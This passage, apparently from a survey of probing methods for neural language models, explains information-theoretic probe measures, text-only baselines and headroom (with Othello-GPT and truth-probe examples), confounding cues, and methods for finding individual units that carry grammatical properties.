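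Even the full curves were uninformative for part of speech. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the linear probe's weights. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues blame the task, since looking up each word's tag in a dictionary built from the training data already gets 86% of English tags right. They recommend full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the word that each word in the sentence depends on. On that task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

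Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the number of labelled examples instead of the probe's complexity. They treat the probe as a learner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them after seeing N examples, d_N. Its Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are cross-entropies, so they measure the learner's predictions against the actual labels. In this set-up, the learner starts with the same predictions with or without the representation, so the score is zero before it sees any examples. With unlimited data, the score approaches the ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and usable information if it cannot.

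Between these two points, the score can be negative. Suppose a few misleading examples make a learner 90% confident in its answers about a balanced label, but it is right only half the time. Its average loss is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 3.32 = 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 bits worse than ignoring the representation.

Pimentel and Cotterell found this effect with real representations. They trained probes on amounts of data ranging from one example to a whole annotated corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. With very little English data, BERT and two related models gave negative scores for dependency labels, while fastText's score was positive. They attribute this to overfitting, since BERT's vectors have many more dimensions than fastText's. With more examples, the contextual models overtook fastText. For part of speech, random word vectors slowly approached fastText as the English data grew,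 as the theory predicts for two representations that both identify the word.

These curves also weaken the case for harder probing tasks. Part of speech is easy to predict with 200,000 labelled words, but representations differ clearly in how quickly a probe learns it from a few hundred. The experiments only approximate the theory. An exact Bayesian calculation was not feasible, so Pimentel and Cotterell trained ordinary neural probes with a penalty on large weights, and the learning curves also depend on that training method.

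### Choosing a measure

The measures answer different questions, and each leaves something for the researcher to justify.

| Question | Measure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How much could an ideal predictor learn about the property? | Mutual information | The probe comes close to the ideal predictor |
| How much does context add to the word? | Gain over a control function | The two probes fall equally short of the ideal |
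| How much can a certain kind of probe extract? | Usable information | The chosen family suits the claim, and there is enough data to find its best member |
| What does a layer add to a baseline? | Conditional usable information | The same, and the baseline contains what the researcher wants to exclude |
| How much effort does it take to learn the labels? | Description length | The prior, or the training procedure and block sizes, are reasonable |
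| How does accuracy change with the probe's complexity? | Pareto frontier | The measure of complexity is meaningful |
| How much can a learner extract after N examples? | Bayesian mutual information | The prior and training method are reasonable |

Conditional usable information is usually the best measure for claims about what a network has made accessible, because computing it requires specifying both the kind of probe and the alternative explanation. Mutual information is a poor fit because, by the injectivity argument, it is the same for every layer. Description length and learning curves are more useful for claims that a property is easy to learn from few labels.

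One set of training runs can produce several of these results. A researcher can train the same probe on growing portions of the data and record its loss on the next portion and on a fixed test set. The online codelength is the sum of the losses on successive portions, plus the bits needed to encode the labels in the first portion. The test losses form a learning curve, and subtracting the final test loss from the entropy of the labels gives an estimate of the usable information.

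## Ruling out cues already present in the text

A probe can pass a control task and have a short description length even if the network has computed nothing about the property. This happens when a simple feature of the text correlates with the label. The activations preserve much of the wording, so the probe can recover the feature and use it to predict the label.

Suppose that in 90% of a corpus's sentences, the noun nearest the verb has the same grammatical number as the subject. A probe could then score 90% on the subject's number even if the network only carried the nearest noun's number forward to the verb. Random control labels would not reveal this, because randomising the labels also breaks their link with the cue. New sentences from the same corpus would not reveal it either, because the cue works equally well there. Comparing with an untrained network is only a partial check, since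 that network may preserve the cue in a form that is harder for the probe to use.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The researcher first declares a restricted description of the input, O, such as its word counts. The full input is I and the property is T. For a numerical property, the reference points are

floor: ρ²_O = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

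ceiling: ρ²_I = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variation in the property that remains once O is known. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the restricted description, and the ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the full input. The difference between them is the headroom. The normalised score U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

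U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means that the probe does only as well as the simple description, and a U of 1 means that it does as well as the full input allows. U is negative if the probe does worse than the simple description. For categorical properties, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

Very different raw scores can have nearly the same U. Garg probed scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and obtained an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97. The probe therefore covered 57% of the distance from floor to ceiling on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

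For text, Garg estimates the floor by training ordinary classifiers or regressions on features such as short character sequences, using the same training examples as the probe. These features often identify the text completely, so in principle they contain as much information as the input. But the floor measures only what a predictor can learn from them with the available examples, so it is closer to usable information than to mutual information. The ceiling is harder to estimate, because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that isn't in the training examples. Garg sets it to 1. The results for text are approximate, because a ceiling that is too high makes a positive U too low, and a floor that is too low makes U too high.

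Place names show why a text-only baseline matters. Earlier researchers trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. For places around the world, the spelling of the name alone gave an R² of 0.61, while the probes reached 0.88 on the 7B model and 0.91 on the 70B model. The probes closed 70% and 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score, so spelling does not explain most of what they found. For places in New York City, spelling gave 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36. Many of those names contain a borough or a number, so these scores are no evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

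### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any line of the opponent's discs they trap to their own colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without receiving a picture of the board. Researchers have tested whether it keeps track of the board, usually with a probe that classifies each square as black, white or empty.

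Much of an Othello position can be read directly from the list of moves, and only the flips require further computation. A square outside the starting position stays empty until somebody plays there, and a new disc has the colour of the player who placed it. Garg therefore built baselines from three increasingly detailed descriptions of the moves, none of which simulates a flip, and tested them on positions from 1,000 random games. The table compares these baselines with linear probes for two ways of labelling the discs.

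| Information available to the floor | Floor, black/white | U of linear probe (accuracy 0.74) | Floor, mine/theirs | U of linear probe (accuracy 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus the latest moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| The same, plus who played on the square and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Always giving the most common answer scores 0.46, so an accuracy of 0.74 for black and white looks like a success. But knowing who placed each disc is enough for 0.80, and

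U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The moves determine the board, so the maximum accuracy achievable from the moves alone is 1. The linear probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of flips.

The linear probe's result on black and white discs is not evidence that the network fails to track their colours, either. A non-linear probe reached 0.89 on the same labels and recovered 45% of the headroom. When Garg labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), even a linear probe reached 0.99. These results are compatible because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine two such facts. A researcher who tested only black and white with a linear probe would have missed that the network represents the board almost perfectly.

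The first column of U values also shows how much the result depends on the floor, since the same probe recovers a third of the headroom above the simplest description and none above the richest. The type of predictor matters too. With a linear predictor, the richest floor for black and white falls from 0.80 to 0.76, and U rises to −0.07. Conditional probing supports the same conclusion, since adding the activations to the richest description lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for mine and theirs.

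Adding enough to the description can always remove the headroom. If the description included the flips, for example, the floor would be 1 and no probe could show anything. The choice of floor therefore has to depend on the scientific question, here whether the network computes flips. Garg recommends fixing O, I and T before looking at any probe scores, and reporting a series of floors when no single choice is clearly right.

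### Truth probes and transfer

Garg also re-examined published difference-of-means probes that separate true statements from false ones. A classifier that received only the wording did little better than chance on most of the datasets, but it reached 0.97 to 0.99 on comparisons between numbers. If all the numbers are below 100, a statement that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, so a classifier can succeed without comparing the two numbers. A probe's success within the number-comparison datasets is therefore little evidence that it detects anything beyond the wording.

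Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because a cue in the wording of number comparisons should be useless for translations. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the wording classifier was at chance. This gives a U of 0.94 and suggests that the probes did not rely only on wording. In a second test, probes trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", scored 0.96 and 0.99 on negated translations in the two Llama-2 models, against a floor of 0.50.

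Two other transfers went badly. A wording classifier trained only on "larger than" got every "smaller than" statement wrong, because openings that make the first kind true make the second kind false. The probes scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model. In the transfer from statements about cities to the same statements with "not", the floor was 0.35 and the probes scored 0.75 and 0.37. Garg does not calculate U when the floor is this far below chance, since the cue's meaning has reversed. In the successful transfers, the training data included both a kind of statement and its opposite, which makes a one-sided cue much less useful.

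The layer also matters, and high accuracy on the kind of data a probe was trained on can hide this. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they consistently called true statements false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

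*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every dataset. A failed transfer therefore does not prove that the network lacks a general representation of truth, because the training data may have led the probe to a narrower one.

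### Two ways for headroom to vanish

A probe can reveal more than the simple description O only if there is headroom, Δ, to recover. Garg writes the property as T = f(O, Z), where Z is a hidden quantity the network must infer, and X is the evidence about Z that the full input adds to O. Δ can be zero in two ways.

One is weak target sensitivity, in which the property hardly depends on Z. If every subject in a corpus stands next to its verb, finding the subject takes no analysis of the sentence, and the nearest noun is always the right one. The floor rises to meet the ceiling. If L(O) is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z, then

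Δ ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

The other is weak identification, in which the property depends on Z but the input reveals little about it. Three-word messages may say almost nothing about the writer's age, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. If M is the most that T can vary as Z changes, then

Δ ≤ M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

Here I(X; Z | O) is the mutual information between the evidence and the hidden quantity once O is known, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

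Garg demonstrated the effect with small transformers that estimate a treatment's effect from the results of several studies. The best estimate depends on each study's reported sampling variance and on how much the studies' true effects differ, which is hidden. The probe predicted the studies' total precision, and O contained only the reported variances. When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, so U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The drop in R² therefore came mostly from weak identification, since the new data contained less information about how much the true effects differ, and not from a worse representation.

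U is unstable when the headroom is small. With a floor of 0.98 and a ceiling of 1, a change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy changes U by 0.5. Comparing the probe directly with the floor is better in such cases, as Garg does for the user-attribute probes.

### Neighbouring words

For grammar, the most obvious cue is the identity of nearby words. Even a probe that receives the vector of a single token has some access to the rest of the sentence, because BERT and ELMo mix information from other words into every vector. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how much of that information a probe can recover. They trained a probe with 64 hidden units on 43,124 examples to identify which of 8,282 possible words appeared near the token.

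The probe identified nearby words correctly 6% to 12% of the time from BERT's word vectors, before the model had mixed in information from other words. It identified the next word correctly 62.3% of the time from layer 3 and the previous word 51.2% of the time from layer 2. Accuracy peaked at 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. With ELMo's first layer, accuracy was about 44% for the words on either side.

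Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe for grammar uses only the identities of neighbouring words. This offers another explanation for the common finding that early layers are best for part of speech and middle layers for sentence structure. Part of speech depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, which are easiest to recover from early layers, while words further away are easiest to recover from BERT's middle layers.

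Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the usual baselines cannot rule out the hypothesis that a probe relies on neighbouring words preserved in the network's representations. Control tasks test memorisation, and word vectors contain no information about a word's neighbours. An untrained network does mix in neighbouring words, but a trained one may preserve them in a more useful form. This possibility weakens the evidence from Zhang and Bowman, whose untrained LSTMs preserved neighbouring words better than the trained ones but were worse for tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann's conclusion that a suitable baseline probably cannot be found until researchers fully understand the model seems too pessimistic. A classifier that receives the word and its neighbours directly, without the network, would show how accurate a probe could be using those words alone. Template sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet"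 can also keep the neighbouring words constant while the subject changes.

### Test sets that reward memorising

In edge probing, a probe classifies a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases from their vectors alone, for example to identify the grammatical relation between two words. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 edge probing datasets for 10 tasks and counted the test items that a classifier could solve by memorizing labels from the training data. The share ranged from 3% for relations between nouns to 98% for one part-of-speech dataset.

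The researchers then removed the memorisable items from the test sets and compared BERT and RoBERTa with copies that had random weights. On part of speech in the English Web Treebank, a collection of annotated web texts, a linear probe scored 79.7% on BERT and 25.9% on its random copy. The reported percentage drops imply scores of about 94% and 63% on the full test set, so removing the memorisable items widened the gap from 31 points to 54. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost a larger share of their accuracy than the trained ones.

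This is good evidence that easy test items had hidden part of the benefit of training, but it does not show that the benefit comes from grammar in context. A trained network gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a probe can classify an unfamiliar noun by its resemblance to familiar ones, without any information from the sentence. A network with random weights lacks these similarities between vectors. Comparing BERT with ordinary word embeddings on the same filtered items would separate the two explanations.

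Filtering made little difference when the task was to decide whether two words are directly connected in the sentence's tree. On the web texts, the linear probe scored 66.5% on BERT and 62.7% on the random copy. The probe's design may be partly responsible, because it received the average of the two words' vectors. A weighted sum of that average only adds a separate score for each word, so the probe cannot check whether the two words fit together. A probe with a hidden layer scored 79.3% on BERT and 72.7% on the random copy.

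### Sentences made of nonsense words

Meaning is also a cue to sentence structure. In "The dog chases the ball", anyone who knows that dogs chase balls can guess which noun is the subject. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed this cue by replacing words with invented ones, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". The example might become "The plome drusks the sneeb", which has the same structure but no recognisable meaning.

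They started from a list of plausible English nonsense words and added regular endings, which gave 1,361 word forms. They then put these into the test sentences of the English Web Treebank wherever the grammatical category matched, and left words such as "the" alone. Each sentence kept its original tree. They trained two probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions:

- The structural probe predicts the distance between each pair of words, counted in steps along the tree. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances.
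- The perceptron probe predicts distances that lead to the correct tree. Its score is the percentage of connections it gets right.

Both probes did worse on nonsense words with all three models, the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The perceptron probe lost 15.4 points on average, though on BERT it still beat the best baseline, which used word embeddings and word positions without context, by 20.4 points. The structural probe had a much smaller lead even on ordinary sentences. One baseline ignores the words and returns the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense, and RoBERTa's fell by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 reached by connecting each word to the next.

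Such baselines do well because the task is simpler than recovering full syntax. The probes ignore the direction and type of each connection, so a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, and some are far more common than others.

The losses show that the probes relied partly on meaning, but they do not measure how much syntax the models represent. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about the models, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences may learn to use meaning even when structural information is also available. They recommend training probes on nonsense sentences too, but had too few invented words to do so. Unfamiliar words may also disrupt the network, though later evidence suggests that at least some grammatical processing survives. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) found considerable overlap between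 the units that matter for judging ordinary English sentences and those that matter for nonsense ones.

### Testing on a different source

Nonsense words remove a cue that the researcher has thought of, but data from another source can expose unanticipated cues, provided the new source does not share them. In the learner essays of Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, for example, 775 of the 806 Italian essays are at level A2 or B1, whereas 373 of the 488 essays in one English collection are at B2 or above. A probe that detects the language or the essay topic can therefore predict the level fairly well without measuring the quality of the writing.

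The probes agreed less with the true levels on collections absent from training, and they lost about 70% of their lead over a model that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. That model scored 0.446 on familiar collections and 0.336 on new ones, and the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The ranking of the probes also changed. The best probe on familiar collections fell from 0.740 to 0.473, while a linear probe on a much smaller model fell from 0.640 to 0.520, the best result on new collections.

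Part of the drop in accuracy may come from differences in how the collections were labelled. Some averaged the scores of three raters, one ranked essays by pairwise comparison, and another used the level of the student's course. If "B1" means different things in different collections, even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose accuracy, and the three-feature model's lower score is consistent with that. Inconsistent labels would not explain why the probes lost most of their lead.

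Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for harmful requests scored above 98% on familiar datasets, but a simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well. On new datasets, the probes detected only 0% to 43% of harmful requests, while still classifying 79% to 95% of harmless requests correctly.

### The order of checks

It makes sense to begin with the cheapest check and finish with the one whose failures are hardest to interpret.

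1. **Text-only baseline.** This requires only the inputs and labels, so a reader can often run it on a published study. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most common answer and a classifier trained on the prompt's text. A single text classifier may be too weak a rival. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, tries single words, word pairs, character sequences and the length of the prompt, and uses the best of them as its baseline.

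2. **Matched or cue-free items.** If the probe beats the baseline, the researcher can remove the remaining suspects one at a time. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balances its training labels so that features of the answer alone carry no information about the target. Another option is to make the cues misleading at test time. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified queries by the capabilities they require, along three dimensions. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes got all three right 60% of the time, against 36% to 39% for three text-only classifiers.

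3. **Transfer to a different source.** Success here is strong evidence against a cue specific to one dataset. Failure could come from such a cue, from inconsistent labels or from a poor choice of layer. The text-only baseline has to make the same transfer, with the same training and test data. In Garg's results, the transfer from number comparisons to translations is convincing, while 0.37 against 0.35 on negated statements about cities gives no reason to think that the probe found anything beyond the wording.

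## Finding which individual units carry the property

Even when a probe outperforms every cue in the text, its score shows only that the layer's activations together predict the property, not which units are responsible. Researchers call the search for those units intrinsic probing. A single unit is much easier to study than a whole layer, because a researcher can list the inputs that activate it, trace its weights and switch it off. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) also hoped that finding important units would help engineers shrink networks and reduce bias.

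### One unit, a few units or a direction

Sometimes one unit is enough to predict a property, and sometimes it takes a small set. In other cases only a direction works, meaning a weighted sum over much of the layer. Suppose each of a layer's 768 units is slightly more active for plural nouns than for singular ones. The two averages differ by 0.2, while each unit also varies randomly, and independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1. A probe that adds up k of these units has an accuracy of

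accuracy = Φ(0.1 √k)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. One unit gives 54%, ten give 62%, a hundred give 84% and all 768 give 99.7%. The linear probe is almost perfect, but no single unit is of much use.

A network may also spread properties over several units because it has more properties to represent than it has units. This is called superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the Pythia language models. Three units in one layer respond to the phrase "social security", and each also responds to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase the researchers observed.

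A probe can also need several units when there is no superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate units for a person's gender, for whether the person is alive, and for particular sports. A probe for living female footballers would need three of these, even if each had only one meaning.

The results also depend on which numbers the researcher counts as units. Each transformer layer contains a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose hidden units each apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of their inputs. The MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the vector that runs from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues expect MLP units to be meaningful more often than single entries of the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each MLP unit separately and nothing comparable ties a property to one entry of the stream. Most of the BERT studies below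 treat the 768 entries of a layer's output vector as units, so they may find properties spread over more units than a study of MLP units would.

### Ranking units by a probe's weights

Dalvi and colleagues rank units with a regularised linear probe. They train it to minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(lᵢ | xᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is the usual loss on the correct labels lᵢ. The λ₁ term penalises the absolute size of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. The λ₂ term penalises their squares, which keeps the probe from choosing one unit arbitrarily out of a group that vary together. The ranking then takes three steps:

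1. For each label, such as "verb", sort the units by the absolute size of their weights.
2. Take the top units that together make up a small percentage of that label's total weight, and put the units selected for any label at the head of the list.
3. Raise the percentage and add the newly selected units, until every unit has a place.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking on LSTM networks for translation and language modelling. These are the results for English parts of speech in a translation network:

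| Units kept | Original probe, other units set to zero | Probe retrained on these units |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

The top units are clearly more useful, but the retrained probe still reaches 80.6% with the bottom tenth of units, so information about part of speech is present almost everywhere. Much of it may just reflect which word is present, since giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%.

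Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many units it took to make up a quarter of each label's weight. Names of months took only a couple, the end-of-sentence marker took fewer than ten, and nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen. A unit that responds to a handful of words can cover the months, but nouns are too varied for that.

A large weight is an imperfect sign that a unit is important. A unit whose activations are ten times larger than another's needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell therefore prefer to choose units by how well a probe performs with them (*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, 2020).

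### Choosing the most informative set

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues look for the set C of at most k units that gives the correct values the highest probability on held-out data:

C* = argmax Σₙ log p(vₙ | h_C,ₙ)

Here vₙ is the correct value for word n, such as "plural", and h_C,ₙ contains only the activations of the units in C. There are far too many possible sets of units to try them all. A greedy search starts with the best single unit and repeatedly adds whichever unit helps most. Even so, choosing 50 units out of 768 this way requires training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes.

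Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value v, they fit a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution to the activations, with mean μ_v and covariance Σ_v, and then apply Bayes' rule:

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σ_v′ p(h | v′) p(v′)

Ignoring a unit means deleting its entry from the mean and its row and column from the covariance. The remaining entries define the correct Gaussian for the other units, so no retraining is necessary.

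They applied this to 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 entries in multilingual BERT's final layer were enough to capture most of what the probe could find about a grammatical property, compared with about 10 entries in fastText's word vectors. Two BERT entries largely separated the English past tense from the present. But the probe assumes that activations are Gaussian, and real ones often are not. Its estimate of mutual information also sometimes fell when they added a unit. Adding a unit cannot reduce true mutual information, so the probe may account for some of the apparent spread of information across units.

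Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, removed the Gaussian assumption. They train one linear probe on constantly changing subsets of units, with the remaining units set to zero, so that a single set of weights θ works reasonably well for any subset. The subset C is the latent, or hidden, variable. Summing over all 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets is impossible, so they maximise a lower bound instead:

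log p_θ(v | h) ≥ E_q[log p_θ(v, C | h)] + H(q)

Here q is a learned distribution over subsets, and its entropy H(q) rewards variety. In the simpler version, each unit d enters the subset independently with probability w_d / (1 + w_d), where w_d is a learned weight. The other version first draws the subset's size at random and then draws a subset of that size.

Stańczak and colleagues compared the methods on 29 combinations of language and property in six languages, using random subsets of multilingual BERT's entries. The scores are the share of the property's entropy that each probe removes, and the latent-variable column gives the version that draws the size first:

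| Units in the subset | Latent-variable probe | Linear probe trained on all units | Gaussian probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 0.31 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.59 | −413.80 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1067.08 |

A negative score means that the probe did worse than ignoring the activations. The Gaussian probe often had good accuracy, but its confident mistakes incurred large penalties in bits. The latent-variable probe was the most reliable on small and medium subsets, though it lost some performance when all the units were available. On six of the combinations, the researchers also trained a separate probe for every subset. With 100 units, these probes scored 0.52, compared with 0.35 for the latent-variable probe, so even the latent-variable probe underestimates what a small set contains.

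A greedy search using the probe selected the 30 entries most informative about number in each language. The lists for English, Arabic, Polish, Portuguese and Russian overlapped significantly. Two random lists of 30 would share only about one entry, so multilingual BERT appears to use some of the same entries for number in different languages.

### Sparse probes

Gurnee and colleagues limit the probe to at most k non-zero weights. They first keep the MLP units whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the property. For small k, an optimisation algorithm can find the provably best set among these units. For larger k, they train a probe, keep the units with the largest weights, retrain, and repeat with fewer and fewer units, from 256 down to one.

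"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) reports a search for individual units that carry over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some units responded almost exclusively to text in one language, such as French. Setting the French unit to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. Doing the same to one French unit in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 MLP units, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, and probably has other units with a similar function.

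A high score for a property does not show that a unit responds only to that property. One unit identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations across the dataset. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. Precision and recall can help show what else a unit responds to. A unit found in the search for passive verbs had high recall but low precision, because it also responded to neighbouring prepositions and some participles.

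Picking the best of many units carries the same risk of a lucky score as picking the best of many layers, and the risk is greater because there are far more units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns AI researchers about this problem with an example from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Similarly, if none of 524,000 units carried a two-way property and their scores were independent, the best unit would still reach about 67% on 200 examples, compared with 57% for the best of 32 layers. The chosen units therefore need to be tested on examples that weren't used to choose them.

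### Two units that track number

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest case of single units carrying a grammatical property. To predict "arrive" in "The letters from the lawyer arrive on Monday", a network has to store the fact that "letters" is plural while it processes the singular "lawyer". Lakretz and colleagues found that two "number units" handled most of this long-distance information.

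They also looked for units that could control when the number units store a subject's number and when they release it. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activation of one "syntax unit" followed the dependency between the main subject and its verb across many sentence constructions. Such units partly controlled the number units. This is stronger evidence than a probe score alone because it describes a plausible mechanism for storing and releasing the number.

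### Two criticisms of ranking units with probes

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that the usual test of unit rankings is flawed. Researchers typically use the same probe both to rank the units and to judge the ranking, by measuring the probe's accuracy with the top k units. That accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, so a good probe may score well even with badly chosen units.

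To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired each ranking with different probes. They used the weight-based ranking of Dalvi and colleagues, the Gaussian ranking of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, and a ranking of their own that needs no probe. Their ranking scores each unit by the differences between its average activations q(z) for the property's values z:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over all pairs of values

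They also reversed each ranking, so that the worst units came first, and added a random order. They tested the resulting seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian probe in 156 settings, which covered nine languages, 13 properties and three layers of multilingual BERT.

In almost half of the settings, the best-first rankings beat the random order, which beat the worst-first rankings. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even worst-first units than the linear probe did with its own best-first ranking, and in other settings the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity once the sets of units were large enough, so some of its success came from memorising words. With small sets, the linear probe was more accurate on units chosen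 by the Gaussian method than on those chosen using its own weights.

Each probe usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse, so the rankings had some value. But a comparison of two rankings is convincing only if both are tested with the same probe.

Their other criticism is that the units that encode a property may not be the ones the network uses. Setting units to zero told them little, because they could do this to about 400 of the 768 entries in layer 2 without changing BERT's error rate. They therefore pushed the selected entries towards another value of the property:

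hᵢ ← hᵢ + αᵢ (qᵢ(z′) − qᵢ(z))

The multiplier αᵢ fell from 8 for the top-ranked entry to 0 for the last. If the network uses the selected entries for tense, this should turn "sleeps" into "slept" and not into an unrelated word. Antverg and Belinkov counted how often BERT's prediction kept the same dictionary form but changed in the intended property. For Spanish gender in layer 2, pushing 50 entries chosen by their ranking did this for 37% of predictions, while setting the same 50 to zero never did. These are the results for layer 12, at the point where pushing more entries brought little further gain:

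| Property | Ranking by probe weights | Gaussian ranking | Ranking by mean differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% with 60 entries | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

The Gaussian method chose the best small sets for probing but did worst here, which supports the distinction between encoding and use. Antverg and Belinkov also conclude that their own ranking is the best at finding the units BERT uses. The evidence for this is weaker, because their ranking selects the units that the test moves furthest. It ranks units by their difference in means, and the intervention moves each unit in proportion to that difference. A multiplier of 8 may also push activations well outside their normal range.

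### Do most units have one job?

For several years, many researchers considered single units a poor place to look for meaning. Anthropic (2023) argued that a unit is not a natural building block for human understanding, because many units respond to unrelated inputs. The standard example was a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and other methods for finding meaningful directions.

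Opinion began to shift in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with MLP units as with the features of sparse autoencoders. That October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of units that respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of those examples. He now argues that the Inception unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share.

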